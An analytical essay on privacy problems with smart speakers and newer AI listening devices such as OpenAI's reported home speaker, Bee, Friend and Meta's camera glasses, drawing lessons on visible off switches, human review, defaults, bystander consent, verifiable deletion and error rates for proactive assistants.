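The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow call it "digital resignation" when people want to control their data but feel they no longer can. Resigned owners would be worried, distrustful and inactive, and would say that precautions are pointless.

Ofcom's report that its participants were "resigned to living with these niggles" is weak evidence for resignation in Draper and Turow's stronger sense. Most participants liked their speakers and thought the problems minor, and people can put up with a minor irritation without feeling powerless.

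Pew's 2026 survey fits the resignation theory better. About six in ten American adults lacked confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and two thirds had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, while about half used chatbots. The theory predicts this combination of distrust and use, but people who distrust a company may also use its product just because they find it useful.

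The Saudi interviews suggest that owners may feel in control of the device in the room but resigned about the recordings a company already has. Participants who unplugged the device evidently believed they could control what the microphone picked up. Several were less confident about what happened to their data afterwards, and one described the privacy settings as "very difficult" because there were too many choices.

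To test whether owners are resigned to the microphones or content with them, researchers would have to ask the same owners whether they want more control over their recordings and whether they believe they could get it. Owners who want more control but don't believe they could get it are resigned, while those who don't want more control may be content. The national surveys of owners asked about worry and trust, and researchers can't use those answers to distinguish the two groups.

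## What the earlier disputes imply for new listening devices

The owner of a smart speaker normally decides when to talk to it, and it records any other speech by mistake. But among newer devices, some wearable recorders are designed to capture conversation all day, and camera glasses can film people who have never met the wearer. OpenAI reportedly wants its first home device to offer help before anyone asks.

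### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI has said little in public about the device. In 2025 it paid $6.5 billion for the hardware company of Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in January 2026 that the company was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of the year (Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026*). In February OpenAI told a court that the device would not ship before the end of February 2027, MacRumors (2026) reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a July interview that a "family of devices" was coming soon but gave no date, according to Gangwar's *Not just one* (2026).

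OpenAI does not seem to have unveiled anything by early December. On 8 December the Chinese technology site IT之家 was still relaying leaks from Bloomberg's Mark Gurman about the shape of the company's device (*OpenAI首款AI硬件曝光*, 2026). Gurman expected a launch in 2027.

The more specific details come from unnamed sources. *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) summarises a July Bloomberg report describing a screenless speaker with a camera and other sensors. The speaker would control appliances, play media, respond to messages and learn about its owner from personal information such as emails. OpenAI reportedly wants it to anticipate what people need. *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (PYMNTS, 2026), also citing Bloomberg, adds that it would be doughnut-shaped, run on a battery and cost $300 to $400.

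In February The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's speaker would recognise faces, much as Apple's Face ID does (MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera*). Gurman reported in December that OpenAI was building the device around ChatGPT Dots, a feature that gives a personality to ChatGPT's ability to operate a computer. With permission, Dots can read a user's email and calendar, and it can shop for users who let ChatGPT manage their money.

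These reports are plausible, but most trace back to Bloomberg, so having several adds little confirmation. They also leave out the most important facts for privacy, which are when the device would send sound or pictures to OpenAI and how long OpenAI would keep them.

A lawsuit could still delay the product, so a late release would not be evidence that the public rejected it. Apple accuses OpenAI of using its trade secrets, which OpenAI denies. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Mendes (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* that OpenAI agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues.

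### Wearable recorders and camera glasses

The table compares the reported speaker with three products as their makers sold them in 2025.

| Device | What it captures | When | Where the data go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's speaker, as reported | Speech, images and other sensor readings, alongside the owner's emails | Unknown | Unknown, though ChatGPT normally runs on servers |
| Bee wristband | Conversation near the wearer | Continuously, unless the wearer mutes it | Bee's servers, which keep text but no audio, according to the company |
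| Friend pendant | Conversation near the wearer | Continuously | Through the wearer's phone to an AI model on a server |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Photos, video and speech | When the wearer presses a button or gives a command | The wearer's phone, and Meta's servers for questions to its assistant |

Bee, a $50 wristband, turns the day's conversations into summaries and reminders. Amazon agreed to buy the startup that makes it in July 2025. A reviewer for The Verge who wore the wristband that year found that it confused television dialogue with events in her own life. This resembles a false wake, except that the mistake ends up in a record of what the wearer supposedly did.

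Friend is a $129 pendant that sends comments about the wearer's life to their phone. In autumn 2025 the company spent more than $1 million on New York subway advertisements, and people scrawled on many of them, some calling the pendant surveillance. The founder, Avi Schiffmann, said he had left white space on the posters so that people would write on them. When Wired's reviewers tried the pendant, someone at a technology event accused one of them of wearing a wire. The graffiti and the accusation show that some people strongly disliked Friend, but not how many.

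Camera glasses have sold much better. In January 2026 Cristiano Amon, who runs the chipmaker Qualcomm, estimated annual shipments of AI glasses at about 10 million and said they could reach 100 million by 2026 or 2027, Axios reported. Qualcomm sells chips for such glasses, so his forecast deserves more suspicion than his estimate of current shipments.

People have objected to Meta's smart glasses. In 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair to a face-search service and used them to find the names of strangers. The students needed only existing tools to add this ability, which the glasses did not have on their own.

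### An off switch that other people can see

The first lesson is that a device's off state should be physical and visible, because owners distrust the mute button and many would rather unplug the speaker.

If OpenAI's speaker has a battery, pulling out the plug will not turn it off. Owners could also carry it from the kitchen to a bedroom, as Bloomberg's sources suggested they would. A sliding cover for the camera and a switch that cuts power to the microphones would largely solve both problems. Neither feature appears in the leaks, but the leakers may have thought them too minor to mention.

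Bee's mute button and the power switch on Meta's glasses help the wearer, but someone sitting opposite can hardly check them. The glasses have a light that comes on when the camera records. In 2021 the Irish and Italian privacy regulators asked Meta, then called Facebook, to show that the small light on its first model was an effective warning. Later models have a more noticeable light, and the camera refuses to record if the wearer covers it. But in 2025 the technology site 404 Media found a hobbyist who disabled the light for $60, so people nearby can only partly rely on it.

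A clear off state does not make people want a product. The Humane AI Pin, a small computer worn on the chest, listened only after the wearer touched it and showed a light when its sensors were active. It still failed, and HP shut it down after buying the company. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions criticism of its slow performance and overheating.

### Human review, before a reporter finds it

The second lesson is to tell customers about human review before someone else does. Amazon, Google and Apple did not do this clearly before 2019, and Apple's mention of it in a security paper gave the company little protection. The notice probably has to appear during setup, in words such as "people may listen to this". The lesson is untested because none of the three companies announced its reviewers prominently beforehand, so none can serve as a comparison.

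Meta repeated the mistake with its glasses. In early 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that contractors in Kenya who labelled material from the glasses had seen people undressing and using the toilet. Meta's terms allowed for human review, but many of the people in the videos had presumably never seen them, and some wearers may not have understood them.

Bee does better if it really discards audio, because employees then can't replay it. They could still read the text, and a written record of a whole day can be more revealing than a few accidental clips. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT let authorised staff and contractors see some conversations. If OpenAI applies the same rules to a speaker with a camera, it should say so before people bring one home.

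### Defaults that outlast the sale

Privacy settings should protect people by default and keep protecting them after they buy the device. This lesson has the best evidence of the six, since few smart-speaker owners ever change their privacy settings. The point about protection after purchase is based on Amazon's removal of local processing from Echos that people already owned.

Meta made a similar change a few weeks later, in April 2025, when it told owners of its glasses that they could no longer stop it from storing their voice recordings, which it could keep for up to a year. Owners could still delete recordings one by one or turn off the spoken command altogether. Like Amazon with the Echo, Meta therefore failed to apply this lesson.

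Bee's promise not to keep audio was a good default, but Bee made it before Amazon bought the company. Customers who chose Bee because it was not one of the large technology companies could not prevent the sale. Such a promise is more useful if it also binds the next owner, for instance through a contract term that the company cannot change without the customer's agreement.

OpenAI has used personal ChatGPT conversations to train its models unless the user opted out. That may be defensible for a chatbot, because people choose what to type. It would be much harder to defend for a speaker in a shared kitchen, where one person's setting would apply to everyone's speech.

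Companies could let existing owners keep a privacy setting for as long as the company supports the device, and tell buyers at the start how long that will be. None of these four makers appears to have promised this. They could fairly object to freezing every setting, since software needs repairs and old features cost money to maintain, but this promise would cover only privacy settings.

### A say for people who didn't buy it

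The hardest lesson for the new devices to apply is to give bystanders a say. That lesson comes from speakers that activated by mistake and recorded partners and guests, some of whom are still suing Amazon. A speaker stays in one household, where people can argue about it, move it or hide it. Someone wearing Friend or Bee may meet dozens of people in a day, and most of them will never learn that the device was listening.

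The light on Meta's glasses gives bystanders some warning, but their only choices are to walk away or complain. Bee and Friend leave it to the wearer to tell people about the device. Doing so before every conversation is awkward and likely to change what people say.

The startup Limitless proposed a better approach in 2024, when it introduced a recording pendant. It advertised a "consent mode" in which the pendant would leave out a new voice until that person had agreed aloud. Meta bought Limitless in December 2025 and stopped selling the pendant. Such a mode could create a legal problem under Illinois's voiceprint law, because a device can recognise an unfamiliar voice only by analysing it and comparing it with voices it knows.

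Face recognition on OpenAI's speaker would involve the same trade-off. The camera would have to examine a guest's face to determine that the guest was not the owner. Face recognition could protect guests if the device did this locally, discarded the result and then stopped listening for anything but a direct request. It could also help OpenAI build a profile of each regular visitor. The outcome would depend on the software, and a guest could not tell which it was by looking at the device.

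### Deletion that someone can check

Deleting a recording should also delete all data derived from it, and someone outside the company should be able to confirm the deletion. This lesson comes from the US government's case over Alexa transcripts that Amazon kept after the recordings were deleted.

The new assistants make complete deletion harder. A device that learns about its owner over months will store conclusions as well as conversations. Suppose someone mentions a pregnancy, and the assistant starts suggesting baby clothes. If the person deletes the conversation but the assistant keeps the conclusion, it still has the most sensitive information. To delete a conversation completely, the assistant would have to find every conclusion drawn from it and remove those that no other source supports.

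Bee solves part of the problem by discarding audio, but the product's usefulness comes from the text, so a control for deleting the text and everything made from it matters more. Meta lets owners delete voice recordings. Neither company gives ordinary customers a way to verify what happens on its servers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute comes closer because outside experts can inspect it, though few customers could check it themselves.

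Courts can also force a company to keep data that it honestly promised to delete promptly. In 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers were suing it over copyright. OpenAI objected, and its obligation to keep storing new conversations ended that September. In the Siri lawsuit, a judge penalised Apple for continuing to delete data. The surest protection is never to collect the data, which favours local processing that doesn't require users to trust anyone.

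### Errors multiplied by every home

The last lesson is to judge mistakes by their total across all homes. Amazon's false wakes are rare for any one device but add up to millions a month.

For a wearable device, the number of people matters as well:

people recorded by mistake = devices × mistakes per device × people within range

If 10 million pairs of glasses each made one unintended recording a month, with three people in view, they would record people by mistake 30 million times a month. The recording rate and the number of people in view are hypothetical. Makers of these products do not seem to publish the figures needed for a real calculation, so none of them can be said to have followed this lesson.

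The right measure is less clear for Bee and Friend. They are meant to pick up ordinary conversation, so most of what would be an error for an Echo is normal operation for them. Even an accurate, low error rate could therefore be almost meaningless to a colleague whose remarks the device recorded as intended. The number of hours of other people's speech that these devices process would be more useful.

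### Whether controversy is cheap

Smart-speaker makers might instead reasonably conclude from their own history that they can launch new devices first and apologise for privacy problems later. American ownership grew throughout the leaks and lawsuits. The Apple and Google settlements and Amazon's penalty over children's recordings total $188 million, which companies that large could pay without much difficulty.

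Some companies may already think this way. In February 2026 The New York Times reported on an internal Meta document that suggested launching face recognition on the company's glasses when the groups most likely to object would be busy with other political matters. Schiffmann went further with Friend by designing posters for hostile people to write on.

Apple and Google stopped human review of recordings within weeks of the 2019 reports and made it depend on users' permission, although sales had not visibly fallen. Regulators, reputation or their own employees must have mattered to them. The costs of these disputes could also still rise, since Amazon faces much larger claims over voiceprints in Illinois.

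Smart speakers may be a poor guide to how people will react to wearables. Most people who dislike an Echo never have to deal with one, and a guest who notices one will usually be too polite to complain. Someone wearing a camera takes it among people who did not choose to be around it and, unlike guests, owe the wearer no politeness. If they object, the customer has to deal with their complaints.

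### Why Google withdrew Glass

Google Glass is the obvious precedent. It was a computer worn like spectacles, with a small display above one eye and a camera beside it. Google began selling it to selected customers for $1,500 in 2013 and to the American public in 2014.

People began objecting to Google Glass before most of them could have seen a pair. A Seattle bar banned it in March 2013. Privacy regulators from several countries wrote to Google that June, and Google said it would not allow face-recognition apps. People called the wearers "Glassholes", a word Google used in 2014 when it advised customers not to be creepy or rude. In January 2015 Google stopped selling Glass to consumers.

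Google Glass had serious problems besides the objections that preceded its withdrawal. It cost more than many laptops, its battery ran down quickly when recording video, and few people had a use for it that a phone didn't serve. In November 2014 Reuters contacted 16 developers of Glass apps and found that nine had stopped work, mostly because of the lack of customers or the limits of the device. This is fairly direct evidence that Glass was withdrawn for commercial reasons, although hostility to it may be one reason there were so few customers.

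Google later sold a version of Glass for workplaces, from 2017 until 2023. In a factory, the wearer had a clear use for Glass, and the employer could set rules for everyone nearby. Either a strong social objection or a weak consumer product would have been a good reason to move it there, so the decision fits both explanations.

The success of Meta's glasses is more informative, because it shows that a camera was not enough to make glasses unsellable. These glasses also put a camera on the wearer's face, but they started at about $300, played music and looked like ordinary Ray-Bans. Attitudes to being filmed may have softened in the decade between the two products, or people may just not notice the newer ones. If people don't notice them, Meta spared wearers embarrassment by making the camera less obvious to everyone else, which is the opposite of the first lesson.

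Social objection probably contributed to the failure of Google Glass, chiefly by making owners reluctant to wear it in public. The objection was probably not enough on its own, because a cheaper and more useful product with the same objectionable feature later sold in the millions. The failure of Glass is a warning to companies whose product is both unpopular with strangers and of little use to its owner, but it is much weaker evidence that public disapproval will stop a product that buyers like.

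### When the device speaks first

The more fundamental reason to doubt the six lessons is that in nearly all the arguments over smart speakers, people assumed a device should wait for a wake word and asked what happened when it didn't. A device that acts unprompted can't rely on a wake word to decide when to step in.

How much a device must listen depends on what prompts it to act. A calendar entry is enough to trigger a reminder to leave for the airport. ElliQ, a companion device for older people that Intuition Robotics released in 2022, offers its users jokes or questions several times a day, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and a timer could trigger many of these. OpenAI's device could often act on email and the time of day, and still require a wake word before it sent any speech. People may dislike an assistant that reads their email, but the email at least belongs to the person who gave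 permission.

To react to conversation, for example by offering a recipe when two people wonder aloud what to cook, the device would have to interpret speech that nobody addressed to it. It could do this locally, but running a capable language model all day would be demanding for a small battery-powered device. If it used OpenAI's servers, it would send ordinary household talk out of the home by design, removing the distinction between always listening and always sending.

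Such a device would also make mistakes of a new kind. Suppose it considered once a minute, for 16 hours a day, whether to send what it had picked up. That is 28,800 decisions in a 30-day month, far fewer than the 2.4 million an Echo makes. To match the Echo's 2.4 false wakes a month, it could be wrong only once in 12,000 decisions:

28,800 / 2.4 = 12,000

Judging whether two people want help is much harder than detecting a fixed phrase, although this sounds easier than one in a million. The two people may also disagree with each other. An engineer can check a recording to see whether someone said "Alexa", but has no such test for whether an interruption was welcome.

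The Live AI feature on Meta's glasses is a partial substitute for constant listening. The wearer starts and ends each session, during which the assistant can see through the camera and answer questions without a wake phrase. A home speaker could work the same way, with a bright light that stayed on throughout the session and a button that anyone in the room could press to end it. Guests would know when the device was following the conversation, and it could offer help unprompted for an hour while people were cooking. But OpenAI seems to want its device to notice useful things even when nobody has thought to turn it on, and a speaker that worked in sessions could not do that.
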